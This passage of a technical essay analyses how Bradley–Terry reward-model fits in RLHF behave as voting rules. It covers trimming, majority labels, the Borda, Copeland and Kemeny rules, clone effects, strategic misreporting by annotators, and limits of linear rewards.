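Statisticians call this perfect fit separation and usually consider it a problem. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) restates the classical result that logistic regression has a finite solution only if the data overlap, meaning that every candidate rule gets at least one observation wrong. Butler and Whelan study the same problem for paired comparisons in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*.

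Christmann and Rousseeuw, in *Measuring overlap in logistic regression*, count how many observations a dataset can lose before the fit no longer has a finite solution, and find that the number is often small. *Trimmed Likelihood-based Estimation in Binary Regression Models* rejects ordinary trimming because it induces separation, and proposes a symmetrically trimmed version. This objection matters to anyone who needs the sizes of the scores, but choosing a winner requires only their order, and between k₁ and k₂ that order is Kemeny's.

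### Trimming the 30 votes

For the ten annotators, k₁ is 9 and k₂ is 11. The results below come from comparing the possible sets of discarded votes and keeping the set with the highest likelihood.

| Votes discarded | Which votes | First | Lead over the other of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | b | 0.15 |
| 1 | The vote for c over b | b | 0.27 |
| 2 | The vote for c over b and one for c over a | b | 0.16 |
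| 3 | Three for c over a | a | 0.28 |
| 4 | All four for c over a | a | 0.52 |
| 5 | All five for c | a | 0.41 |
| 6 | All five for c and one for b over a | a | 0.69 |
| 7 | All five for c and two for b over a | a | 1.10 |
| 8 | All five for c and three for b over a | a | 1.79 |
| 9 | All five for c and all four for b over a | a | Unlimited |
| 10 | The same nine and any other vote | a | Unlimited |
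| 11 | The same nine and any two others, or the 11 against b ≻ a ≻ c | a or b | Unlimited |

Trimming first removes the lone vote for c over b, because the standard fit gives it a probability of 0.24, the lowest of any vote. Without that vote, b's record against c is unanimous and b's lead over a nearly doubles. A little trimming can therefore strengthen a response that loses to another by majority.

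The change of winner depends on small differences in log-likelihood. With two discards, the best log-likelihood is −15.00, while discarding two votes for c over a would give −15.02 and put a first. With three discards, dropping three votes for c over a gives −12.97, compared with −13.09 for dropping the vote for c over b and two for c over a.

Once five votes are discarded, c has no wins left, so its score falls without limit. The gap between a and b then depends only on the votes between them, and is log(6/4) at five discards, log(6/3) at six, log(6/2) at seven and log(6/1) at eight. At nine, the remaining 21 votes all agree with a ≻ b ≻ c.

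The alternating algorithm can miss this result. Suppose it starts from the standard fit and discards nine votes. The standard fit gives votes for a over b a probability of 0.46 and votes for b over a a probability of 0.54, so the algorithm discards the five votes for c and four of the six for a over b. The refit puts b ahead of a by log 2, because b now has four votes to a's two. The same nine votes are still the least likely, so the algorithm stops with b first.

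With three discards, it again stops with b first, this time by 0.02. Both papers start from equal scores, which makes all votes equally likely at first, so the initial discards are arbitrary and may decide the winner. Running the algorithm from many starting points and keeping the best fit reduces this risk.

The rates in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* fall in the range where the winner changes. Dropping 5 per cent of 30 votes removes one or two and leaves b first. Dropping 10 per cent removes three, and the best fit then puts a first, though the alternating algorithm may not.

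In this example, the best fit has the Kemeny order after three discards, but only a perfect fit guarantees that order, and a perfect fit requires nine discards. The number required also depends on the noise. Ten more annotators who choose at random would add 30 votes, about half of which would contradict any given ranking, so the Kemeny ranking would contradict about 24 of the 60 votes and the runner-up about 26. Discarding a third of the votes allows a perfect fit with the original ten annotators, but not with all 20. To choose h correctly, a developer would have to know in advance roughly how many votes the Kemeny ranking contradicts.

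Trimming can also produce a preference where there was none. If 100 annotators split evenly between two responses and the fit discards ten votes, the best fit keeps 50 votes for one response and 40 for the other. The gap in scores is log 1.25, or 0.22, but the votes don't determine which response gets the higher score.

### Correcting votes instead of discarding them

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) keeps every vote but adds a correction δ_i to some of them. Vote i has probability σ(r_winner − r_loser + δ_i), with δ_i assumed to be zero for most votes. If any h corrections could take any value, maximizing the likelihood would make all h infinite. Those votes would then have probability 1 whatever the scores, so the result would be the same as trimming them.

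A common way to keep most corrections at zero is to penalize each unit of δ by λ. The best correction then raises an unlikely vote's probability to 1 − λ, so the vote pulls on the scores with a fixed force of λ. In the standard fit, a vote with fitted probability q pulls with a force of 1 − q.

For the ten annotators, any λ below ½ leads to an exact tie between a and b. To check this, suppose that a and b have equal scores. The votes between them all pull with force λ, which gives a net pull of 0.2λ towards a. Response a is in balance if

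0.2λ + 0.6(1 − q_ac) − 0.4λ = 0,

and b is in balance if

−0.2λ + 0.9(1 − q_bc) − 0.1λ = 0.

Both equations give a fitted probability of λ/3 that c wins, so a and b do have equal scores, as they did with the hinge loss. The tie depends on these particular shares. For the 50 annotators in the earlier example, 62 per cent of whom prefer a to b, the same calculation puts a first.

### Discarding whole annotators

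If some annotators are careless, it may make more sense to remove people than individual votes. *Users as Annotators* (2025) infers how attentive each user is and trains a model with DPO on data from only the most attentive 80 per cent of users, 60 per cent and so on. Removing a small percentage was enough when most users were attentive. Stricter filtering worked better when many were careless, but filtering too strictly can leave too little data.

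Trimmed likelihood can also treat each annotator as a unit, discarding those whose votes are jointly least likely. Each of the ten annotators votes on every pair, so the fit to those who remain still ranks by Borda count. Trimming first removes the annotator who holds c ≻ b ≻ a, which leaves a and b tied at 12 points each. It then removes one of the three who hold b ≻ c ≻ a, and a leads by 12 points to 10. After four removals, only the six who hold a ≻ b ≻ c remain, and the model fits their ranking perfectly.

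When annotators rank all the responses, a perfect fit requires everyone who remains to hold the same ranking. The limit is therefore the ranking of the largest group that agrees completely, which may differ from the Kemeny ranking. Consider another ten annotators:

- four hold c ≻ b ≻ a;
- three hold a ≻ b ≻ c;
- three hold b ≻ a ≻ c.

Six of the ten annotators rank c last, and the Kemeny ranking is b ≻ a ≻ c. But discarding six annotators leads to c ≻ b ≻ a, because that is the only ranking four annotators share. Discarding 11 of the 30 votes would instead lead to b ≻ a ≻ c. The results differ because trimming votes depends only on how many votes each side of a pair receives, while trimming annotators also depends on which votes come from the same person.

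That largest group shrinks as the number of responses grows. Ten responses have more than 3.6 million possible rankings, so perhaps no two annotators would rank all ten the same way. The limit would then be a single annotator's ranking, and the likelihood could not determine which annotator's.

### Fitting to majority labels

In the original example, trimming removes the nine minority votes on the three pairs. A developer can remove them directly by giving each pair a single label, set by the majority of its raters. The only difference from trimming is that a majority of six and a majority of nine both become one label.

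With one majority label for every pair, the Bradley–Terry fit computes the Copeland rule. The proof replaces p_ab in the earlier derivation with 1 if the majority prefers a and 0 if it prefers b. The condition at the maximum becomes

Σ_b σ(r_a − r_b) = number of majorities that a wins.

The rest of that derivation is unchanged, so winning more majorities means a higher score. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) state this as Lemma 3.5 of *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* and use it in Theorem 3.4 to show, among other things, that a fit to majority labels ranks a Condorcet winner first.

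A Condorcet winner never loses a majority, so its score grows without limit and the maximum in the lemma doesn't exist. Adding an L2 penalty ensures that a maximum exists and, as in the standard fit, leaves the order unchanged. For the ten annotators, a penalty with λ = 0.1 gives scores of 1.76, 0 and −1.76.

Without a penalty, the fit still gives Copeland's order if we read the order from how the scores separate. The responses fall into groups, possibly of one, and each member of a higher group beats every member of a lower one. The gaps between groups grow without limit. Within a group of several responses, the majorities form cycles and the scores stay a finite distance apart, in order of majorities won. Every response in a higher group also wins more majorities than any response in a lower one, so the order between groups matches Copeland's too.

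The earlier example with five responses, where Copeland and Kemeny disagree, confirms the result. Response a narrowly beats b, c and d but loses to e, which nine in ten annotators prefer to a. The fit to majority labels still puts a first, with a score of 0.91, compared with 0 for b, c and d and −0.91 for e. No Kemeny ranking puts a first.

Majority labels also help when some pairs have many more raters than others. Unequal numbers of comparisons can change the winner in the standard fit, but with majority labels every pair contributes exactly one label. The proof still requires a label for every pair and a separate score for each response, and the result can change when a model computes scores from shared features.

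The drawback is that the fit no longer reflects the margin of each majority. In the penalised fit for the ten annotators, the gap between a and b equals the gap between b and c, and the fitted share is 0.85 for both pairs, although one majority is six to four and the other nine to one.

It is unclear how often developers flatten labels like this. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent deployments do so and treat the discarded information as noise. They cite eight works, including Anthropic's papers on constitutional AI and red teaming, a survey of feedback methods, and a paper on releasing each annotator's labels. Surveys and discussions of annotation are only indirect evidence of what developers do in training.

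Xiao and colleagues mention that some studies assume majority labels, but they assume only one annotator per comparison, since a second would double the cost. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) describes the same merging of votes into one label in image recognition, where standard datasets publish only one label per image even though several people judged it.

### One annotator per pair

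If only one person judges each pair, every label is already 0 or 1, so replacing it with the majority label changes nothing. Xiao and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.3 that in this case a Bradley–Terry fit ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one, and returns the majority ranking if there is one. They offer this as an explanation of why reinforcement learning from human feedback works well in practice despite the known failures of Borda count.

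But in this theorem, the majority label for each pair is a single annotator's vote. The fit therefore depends on who happened to judge each pair, and their votes may not reflect the population. Suppose the developer draws one of the ten annotators at random for each pair, independently. Response a wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Response b wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.4 × 0.9, which is also 0.36, and response c wins both with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. With the remaining probability of 0.24, the labels form a cycle and all three responses tie.

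So b comes first as often as a, although a is the population's Condorcet winner. The labels reproduce the full majority ranking a ≻ b ≻ c only 32 per cent of the time. The theorem is correct, but it can't explain why a model would satisfy most annotators. Xiao and colleagues say the agreement with majority rule is largely incidental and results from limited annotation budgets.

The result is different again if one annotator judges all the pairs for a prompt. Xiao and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of labelers who each ranked between four and nine responses, which gives a comparison for every pair. A fit to one person's ranking returns that ranking. If one of the ten annotators were chosen at random, a would come first with probability 0.6, b with 0.3 and c with 0.1, in proportion to their first-choice votes.

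These figures apply to a single prompt with its own scores. A reward model that treats similar responses alike combines labels from many prompts, which recovers the shares. With one random annotator per pair, a wins an average of 1.2 comparisons per prompt, b wins 1.3 and c wins 0.5, which are their Borda sums. If the model learns one score for each kind of response, it ranks b first, even though a and b have equal chances on any single prompt.

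### How many raters it takes

Suppose now that k annotators, drawn at random, judge each pair and that the developer keeps the majority label. If k is odd, the probability that this label favours a over b is

ρ_k(p_ab) = Σ C(k, i) p_ab^i (1 − p_ab)^(k−i), summed over i from (k+1)/2 to k,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i raters from k. Cheng and colleagues use the same binomial formula for the probability that a majority is correct. With three raters, it reduces to 3p² − 2p³.

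When the model combines labels from many such draws, the observed shares are ρ_k(p_ab) instead of p_ab. The derivation of Borda count applies to any set of shares, so the fit ranks each response by the sum of its transformed shares.

| Raters per pair | Share for a over b and for a over c | Share for b over c | Sum for a | Sum for b | Sum for c | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.900 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 0.50 | b |
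| 3 | 0.648 | 0.972 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 0.38 | b |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.991 | 1.37 | 1.31 | 0.33 | a |
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | a |

Majority labels give Borda count with one rater per pair and Copeland as the number of raters grows without limit. More raters help a because its majorities of 0.6 have room to grow, while b's majority of 0.9 over c is already close to 1. With three raters, the transformed sums still favour b, so a developer who replaces each pair's three labels with their majority would still get b as the winner. Adding a fourth rater makes no difference if a coin flip decides ties, because the probabilities are exactly the same as with three.

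Replacing votes with a majority label helps if dissent is error. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) derives the majority label's error rate from that of the raters and finds, on image labels with artificial errors, that voting greatly reduces errors when they are infrequent. If each rater errs independently 20 per cent of the time, the majority errs 10 per cent of the time with three raters and 6 per cent with five. By the same formula, a sincere minority of 40 per cent receives only 35 per cent of the labels with three raters and 32 per cent with five.

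Majority labels also make the fitted scores larger. For the ten annotators, the gap between a and c rises from 1.03 with one rater to 1.43 with three and 1.68 with five, although nobody's preferences have changed. Cheng and colleagues prove more generally that, for normally distributed inputs, majority labels from m raters inflate the coefficients by a factor of order √m. In tuning, larger scores have the same effect as a weaker penalty for moving away from the base model.

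Cheng and colleagues compare this with fitting every rater's label separately. If the logistic model is right, fitting separate labels is more efficient, because the variance of the estimated direction falls as 1/m instead of 1/√m. If the model is wrong, adding raters stops improving the fit to separate labels but still improves the fit to majority labels. In their experiments on two real datasets and one partly synthetic one, majority labels gave worse calibration and more classification errors than separate labels.

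Their theory assumes that all raters apply the same underlying classifier and differ only through noise. For comparisons, this means that one set of scores generates everyone's votes. In most such models the voting rules agree under equal sampling, so the choice between separate and majority labels affects only precision, whereas among the ten annotators it affects the winner.

Without combining prompts, the result depends heavily on which raters are drawn, even with five per pair. If a different random group of three judges each pair once, a wins both its comparisons with probability 0.42 and b wins both of its with probability 0.34. With groups of five, the probabilities are 0.47 and 0.31. Each pair would need more than 60 raters for a to win both with 90 per cent probability.

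## Checking which voting properties are gained and lost

Moving a Bradley–Terry fit from Borda count towards Kemeny or Copeland can rank *a* first, as most of the ten annotators want. But it also loses some properties that Borda count has and the other two rules lack.

In voting theory, a rule satisfies participation if no voter would get a winner they like better by not voting. It satisfies reinforcement if two groups that reach the same result separately also reach it when they vote together. A Condorcet loser is a response that loses to every other response by majority vote. Copies are responses that annotators regard as nearly the same, such as paraphrases. The table assumes free scores and equally sampled pairs.

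| Property | Borda | Copeland | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner comes first | No | Yes | Yes |
| A majority's first choice comes first | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pairwise majority consistency | No | Yes | Yes |
| Participation | Yes | No | No |
| Reinforcement | Yes | No | For the whole ranking, not for the winner alone |
| A Condorcet loser never comes first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A Condorcet loser always comes last | No | Yes | Yes |
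| Pareto optimality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adding copies never changes the winner | No | No | No |
| Nobody can gain by misreporting | No | No | No |
| Quick to compute for many responses | Yes | Yes | No |

Pareto optimality survives every change of rule in the table, although a reward model that can't score each response freely may violate it.

### What majorities gain

The ten annotators' votes illustrate all three gains. Borda ranks b above a, even though a is the Condorcet winner, the first choice of six annotators and the top of the majority ranking. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out that standard RLHF can therefore miss both a Condorcet winner and a majority's first choice. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that this does not happen if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, because the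 Condorcet winner then has the highest score.

Copeland puts a Condorcet winner first because no other response can win as many majorities. Kemeny also puts it first, because moving it to the top of a ranking reverses only pairs in which most voters prefer it. If the majorities on all pairs form a ranking, that ranking contradicts only the minority on each pair, so no other ranking can contradict fewer votes.

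If most annotators rank a response first, it beats every other response by at least that majority, so it is also a Condorcet winner. *Differential Voting* nevertheless marks Kemeny as failing to elect a majority's first choice. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, list Kemeny as electing it, which is correct with free scores.

Under Borda, a response can need far more than a majority of first-place votes to win. Suppose a share s of annotators rank a first and b second, and the rest rank b first and a last. With m responses, a averages s(m − 1) points per annotator and b averages s(m − 2) + (1 − s)(m − 1). Response a wins only if s is above (m − 1)/m, which is two thirds with three responses and 90 per cent with ten.

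### When an extra vote backfires

Borda satisfies participation because an annotator who prefers a to b always gives a more points than b, so their vote can't help b overtake a.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can guarantee participation when there are at least four alternatives and 25 voters. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) lowered the 25-voter threshold to 12 and found a rule that satisfies both properties with four alternatives and up to 11 voters.

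For Kemeny, a small example is enough. Take 11 annotators and four responses:

- three hold a ≻ d ≻ b ≻ c;
- three hold b ≻ c ≻ a ≻ d;
- two hold d ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a;
- two hold c ≻ a ≻ d ≻ b;
- one holds a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ c.

The Kemeny ranking is a ≻ d ≻ b ≻ c, which contradicts 25 votes. The runner-up, b ≻ c ≻ a ≻ d, contradicts 27. Two more annotators then join, both with the ranking c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d. Each of them disagrees with the first ranking on four pairs and with the second on only two. The totals become 33 and 31, and no other ranking contradicts fewer than 32 votes, so b replaces a as the winner. Both new annotators prefer a to b, so joining gave them a worse result than not voting. Under Borda, a wins before and after they join.

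Annotators rarely know enough to abstain for this reason. The failure matters more when a developer recruits extra annotators from a group to represent it better, because the new annotators' honest votes can produce a winner that the group likes less.

### Merging two groups

Borda also satisfies reinforcement because points add up when groups merge, and *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (2026) lists reinforcement among Borda's properties. The Bradley–Terry fit inherits this property when all pairs are sampled equally, but not when some pairs are missing, as the pooled datasets of Noothigattu and colleagues showed.

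Even when every pair has votes, two groups can each have the same Copeland winner but elect a different one when their votes are combined. In the earlier example with five responses, a narrowly beats b, c and d but loses to e by 0.8, and Copeland ranks a first with three wins. Copeland also ranks a first in a second, slightly smaller group that has the same preferences with d and e exchanged. When the groups vote together, a loses clearly to both d and e and has only two wins. The larger group decides the result on pairs where the groups have equal and opposite margins, so d beats a, b and e and comes first.

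Kemeny keeps reinforcement for whole rankings. A ranking contradicts as many votes in the merged group as in the two groups combined, so a ranking that contradicts the fewest votes in each group also contradicts the fewest in total. H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that Kemeny is the only rule that combines this property with neutrality (equal treatment of all alternatives) and a version of the Condorcet criterion. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) restates the result and illustrates the size of the NP-hard search for a Kemeny ranking by noting that 16 candidates have about 21 trillion possible rankings.

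The guarantee doesn't extend to the winner alone, as Condorcet's 81 voters show. Saari removes 33 of them because their rankings form circles. Among those 33, three Kemeny rankings tie, each with a different candidate on top, so B is one of the tied winners. B also wins among the other 48. Reinforcement for winners would therefore require B to win overall, but Kemeny elects A, who narrowly beats B. In arguing for B, Saari is in effect demanding this stronger kind of reinforcement.

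### The response that loses to every other

A Condorcet loser has a share below one half against every opponent, so its average share is also below one half. The average over all responses is one half, so some other response has a higher Borda count.

The Borda count is the only rule based on points for rank positions that never elects a candidate who loses to every other candidate head to head. Peter Fishburn and William Gehrlein published this result in 1976, as Doi and Nakamura (2026) recall in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*. Borda gave an example with 21 voters. Eight hold A ≻ B ≻ C, seven hold B ≻ C ≻ A and six hold C ≻ B ≻ A. Counting first choices elects A, although A loses to each of the others by 13 votes to 8. The Borda count elects B, with 28 points to C's 19 and A's 16.

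A would also win most often if one randomly chosen annotator judged all the pairs for each prompt, because each response would then win in proportion to the number of annotators who rank it first.

Copeland and Kemeny always rank a Condorcet loser last, but Borda can rank one higher. If all ten annotators reversed their rankings, a would lose to both others but still rank above b under Borda, with a sum of 0.8 to b's 0.7.

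### Near-duplicate responses

Under Borda, a response can win because an inferior copy of it was added. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) gives an example in which 62 voters prefer a to b and 38 prefer b to a. If we add b₂, a copy of b that everyone ranks just below b, then a gets 62 points against each version, for a total of 124. Response b gets 38 points against a and 100 against b₂, for a total of 138, and wins. Each further copy raises b's total by 38 points more than a's, so enough copies can make b win however large a's lead was, as long as someone prefers b to a.

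For the ten annotators, adding an inferior copy of a would put a first, with a sum of 2.2 to b's 1.7. Adding an inferior copy of b would instead widen b's lead, to 2.3 against 1.8. Whoever supplies the responses could therefore choose the winner by adding a copy, without changing anyone's preferences.

Copies of a third response can also change the order of the other two. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) construct a population in which 64 per cent of choices favour a over b, 64 per cent favour b over c and 55 per cent favour c over a. Borda ranks a first and c last. Adding an exact copy of c puts b first, because b does much better than a against c and comparisons with c now count twice.

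| Versions of c | Borda winner | Copeland winner | Kemeny winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | Three-way tie | a |
| 2 | b | b | a |
| 3 | b | b | b |

Copeland counts b's win over each version of c separately. With one version of c, the Kemeny ranking is a ≻ b ≻ c, which contradicts only c's margin of 0.10 over a. Each added version contributes another 0.10, so with three versions the total is 0.30, and the Kemeny ranking instead contradicts a's margin of 0.28 over b.

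These failures occur only when there is a cycle. A Condorcet winner beats every copy of every other response, so it stays first under Copeland and Kemeny. If the winner itself is copied, it and its copy take the first two places. So for the ten annotators, however many copies are added, only a copy of a can replace a in first place.

Some voting rules, such as ranked pairs and instant-runoff voting, withstand exact copies even when there is a cycle. Ranked pairs accepts majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle, and needs only the pairwise shares. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses it to let a jury of personalised reward models choose among a language model's responses, because such responses tend to come in clusters. However, instant-runoff voting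 requires full rankings, and *Cloning in Elections* (2014) notes that it can fail to elect the Condorcet winner.

### The weighted Bradley–Terry loss

Procaccia and colleagues proposed the remedy mentioned earlier, which weights each response a by w_a, the fraction of the response space nearest to it. The fit minimises

−Σ w_a w_b p_ab log σ(r_a − r_b) + (λ/2) Σ w_a r_a².

Suppose three responses lie at corners of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside the third response changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third response and its copy have a combined weight of 0.42, close to the original 0.375.

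The guarantee covers scores as well as the winner. For any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no existing score by more than δ, and the new response's score is within δ of the score of the one it nearly copies. The standard fit lacks this property. The weighted fit is still a Borda count with weighted opponents, so it isn't guaranteed to rank a Condorcet winner first.

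The guarantee requires shares that vary smoothly across the space, which can fail when people agree about a tiny difference. In the example with 62 and 38 voters, everyone prefers b to b₂, so the share is 1 however similar the two are. If a has weight ½ and b and b₂ have ¼ each, the weighted count is 0.560 for a and 0.565 for b, so adding the inferior copy b₂ still changes the winner from a to b.

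In a practical test, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. The standard fit gave romance the highest average score on the original data, but art the highest after near-copies were added. The weighted fit's averages hardly changed. The test used one prompt and simulated annotators, and the researchers draw no conclusion about how often copies cause problems in real data. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) tested voting rules on data from figure skating and public deliberation. The closer two candidates were to being copies, the more often the rules satisfied a strong form of independence from them.

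The weights can also be combined with the sigmoid loss, which leads to Kemeny. The penalty for contradicting the margin between a and b is then multiplied by w_a w_b. Exact copies of c divide c's weight among them, so their total penalty stays the same, and a remains first in the example above however many copies there are. A Condorcet winner still comes first, because moving it to the top of a ranking lowers some penalties and raises none.

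### Strategic answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda gives annotators a reason to misreport. Of the ten annotators, six rank a first. Suppose two of these six falsely report a ≻ c ≻ b. Response b drops from 13 points to 11, c rises from 5 to 7, and a wins with 12. The winner under the Bradley–Terry fit also changes from b to a, although neither annotator has changed any vote that involves a.

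The annotator who holds c ≻ b ≻ a could respond to this tactic by reporting b ≻ c ≻ a, which would bring b back to a tie with a. The tactic could also go wrong if all six supporters of a placed b last. Then c would have 11 points, and the three annotators with b ≻ c ≻ a could move c to the top of their rankings. Response c would win with 14 points, although nine of the ten annotators prefer b to c.

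Under Copeland or Kemeny, nobody could gain by lying in this example. The six supporters of a already have their favourite. The other four already vote against a in both of its comparisons, so lying can't add votes against it. More generally, people who prefer b to a Condorcet winner can't overturn the winner's victory over b by lying. To get b chosen, they would have to make the winner lose to some third response and so create a cycle.

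Annotators can sometimes make a response they prefer win by misreporting their rankings. Suppose three annotators hold a ≻ b ≻ c, two hold c ≻ a ≻ b and four hold b ≻ a ≻ c. Response a beats both others. If the four supporters of b falsely place a last, c beats a by six votes to three, and the majorities form a cycle. The ranking that contradicts the fewest votes is then b ≻ c ≻ a, so b becomes the Kemeny winner. Copeland ends in a three-way tie, which a tie-break could settle in favour of b.

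No choice of loss can remove this problem entirely. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) includes the theorems of Gibbard (1973) and Satterthwaite (1975) among the impossibility results that rule out an ideal voting rule. Together they imply that if at least three alternatives can win and voters may hold any ranking, every rule that always picks a single winner without using chance either follows one fixed voter or sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting their ranking. Using one randomly chosen annotator's ranking for each prompt removes the incentive to misreport, but it gives up the benefit of combining opinions.

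*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adapts the requirement to language models. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can expect to get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever data the others supply. A weaker version allows a gain of at most ε. Most annotators see few pairs and don't know how others will vote, which limits what one person can do. An organised group can do more, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that contributors can influence the result through the comparisons they supply as well as through their answers.

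### Fits that lie between the rules

The table describes Borda, Copeland and Kemeny exactly, but a robust fit at a moderate setting can lack the guarantees of all three. One example is the gamma fit with γ = 1, which ranks *a* first on the original ten annotators' votes.

In another group of four annotators, two rank a ≻ b ≻ c and two rank c ≻ b ≻ a. They split evenly on every pair, so the fit gives all three responses equal scores. Reinforcement would require a to stay first when the groups vote together. But among all 14 annotators, p_ab and p_ac are both 0.57 and p_bc is 0.79, and the fit puts b ahead by about 0.02.

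The fit therefore violates reinforcement, which Borda always satisfies and Kemeny satisfies for whole rankings. Here Borda ranks b first both before and after the merger, and Kemeny ranks a first both times. The fit also fails to rank the Condorcet winner, a, first, although eight of the 14 annotators do. Copeland and Kemeny always rank a Condorcet winner first.

The gamma and density power fits never give a Condorcet loser the highest score, at any setting. For each candidate a, their equations require the sum of W(σ(r_a − r_b) − p_ab) over a's opponents b to be zero, where the weights W are positive, σ(r_a − r_b) is the fitted share and p_ab is the observed share. If a Condorcet loser had the highest score, each of its fitted shares would be at least one half and each of its observed shares would be below one half. Every term would then be positive, so the sum couldn't be zero. Adding an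 L2 penalty doesn't change this.

Whether a fit ranks the Condorcet winner first can depend on how it limits the scores. With the sigmoid loss, an L2 penalty can put b first on the ten annotators' votes. Lanctot and colleagues instead give every score the same floor and ceiling, and prove that a Condorcet winner then has the highest score. Raising its score reduces the loss on every one of its comparisons, so the score rises to the ceiling.

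Other responses can also reach the ceiling. For the ten annotators and the loss σ(−d/τ), responses a and b tie at the ceiling if the floor and ceiling are less than about 2.6τ apart. With a wider range, response a ranks strictly first.

Lanctot and colleagues also compared their method's rankings with Kemeny's on 865 sets of votes from a public archive. On average, the two rankings disagreed on at most 4.3 per cent of pairs. That is a good approximation for a problem so hard to solve exactly, but a low average doesn't guarantee that reinforcement holds for any particular set of votes.

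## When the reward model cannot score each response freely

A real reward model computes its scores from features of the text, so it can also score responses nobody has compared. In the simplest version, each response a has a list of numbers x_a, its feature vector, and its score is a weighted sum of them, r_a = θ · x_a. Training chooses only the weights θ. Ge and colleagues call the study of voting under this restriction linear social choice. The restriction holds for a reward model whose last layer takes a weighted sum of features from a language model, as long as training doesn't change those features.

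The restriction weakens the condition that led to Borda count. Let e_a = Σ_b [p_ab − σ(r_a − r_b)] be the amount by which the fit misses a's total share. With free scores, e_a is zero for every response. Changing one weight, however, moves all the scores at once, in proportion to the feature's values, so a linear Bradley–Terry fit satisfies only

Σ_a e_a x_a = 0,

which is one equation per feature. The errors also add up to zero, because one response's excess is another's shortfall. If there is at most one more response than there are features, and the feature vectors are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane and so on), these equations force every e_a to zero and the fit is Borda count again. With more responses than that, the totals can be wrong, and so can their order.

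### Rankings that no weights can produce

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the shortest example. Three responses are described by a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight on that feature ranks them from highest value to lowest, and a negative weight reverses the order, so a linear reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings.

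For the ten annotators, the winner then depends on which response lies in the middle. The table assumes equal spacing.

| Middle response | Available rankings | Bradley–Terry fit | Votes contradicted by the two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | a ≻ b ≻ c, c ≻ b ≻ a | a ≻ b ≻ c | 9 and 21 |
| a | b ≻ a ≻ c, c ≻ a ≻ b | b ≻ a ≻ c | 11 and 19 |
| c | a ≻ c ≻ b, b ≻ c ≻ a | b ≻ c ≻ a | 17 and 13 |

All three rows use the same votes. In each row, the available ranking that contradicts the fewest votes matches the result of the Bradley–Terry fit, so switching to a Kemeny-like loss would not help response a in the last two rows. With two features and the three responses at the corners of a triangle, all six rankings are available, and the results are the same as when the model can score each response freely.

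A response between two others can never come first. With more features, the highest linear score likewise belongs to a response at a corner of the cloud of feature vectors, never to one strictly inside it. Ge and colleagues use this to show that the majority ranking can be out of reach even if every annotator's ranking is available. Their example has three annotators, three features and seven responses. Six responses lie one unit from the origin, in both directions along each axis, and the seventh lies inside them at (¼, ¼, ¼). Each annotator cares mostly about a different feature, ranks the response that is best on that feature first, and ranks the seventh second. The seventh therefore beats every other response by majority, but no weights can put it first. Linear rewards are thus a poor fit for annotators who would settle on a compromise.

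### Reversing a unanimous preference

Ge and colleagues assume that each annotator ranks the responses by their own weights, so every individual ranking is available. They also require pairwise majority consistency only when the majority ranking is available. Even so, they prove in Theorem 3.1 that a large class of losses violates both this property and Pareto optimality, which all three voting rules satisfied with free scores. The class contains non-negative losses that are lower at some score gap than at a tie and are either strictly convex, or convex and never rising as the winner's lead grows. It includes the logistic, hinge and exponential losses, IPO's squared loss, and the logistic loss with label smoothing.

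The proof uses three responses and a near-copy of each. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives 60 per cent of annotators weights (1, 1) and 40 per cent weights (−1, 0). Solving the fitted equations for these values gives the last column.

| Response | Features | Score for the 60 per cent | Score for the 40 per cent | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
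| a′ | (1.99, 1) | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.54 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.28 |
| b′ | (0.99, 1) | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.28 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All annotators prefer c′ to c, but the fit ranks c higher. It also fails to return the majority ranking, which is the ranking held by the 60 per cent.

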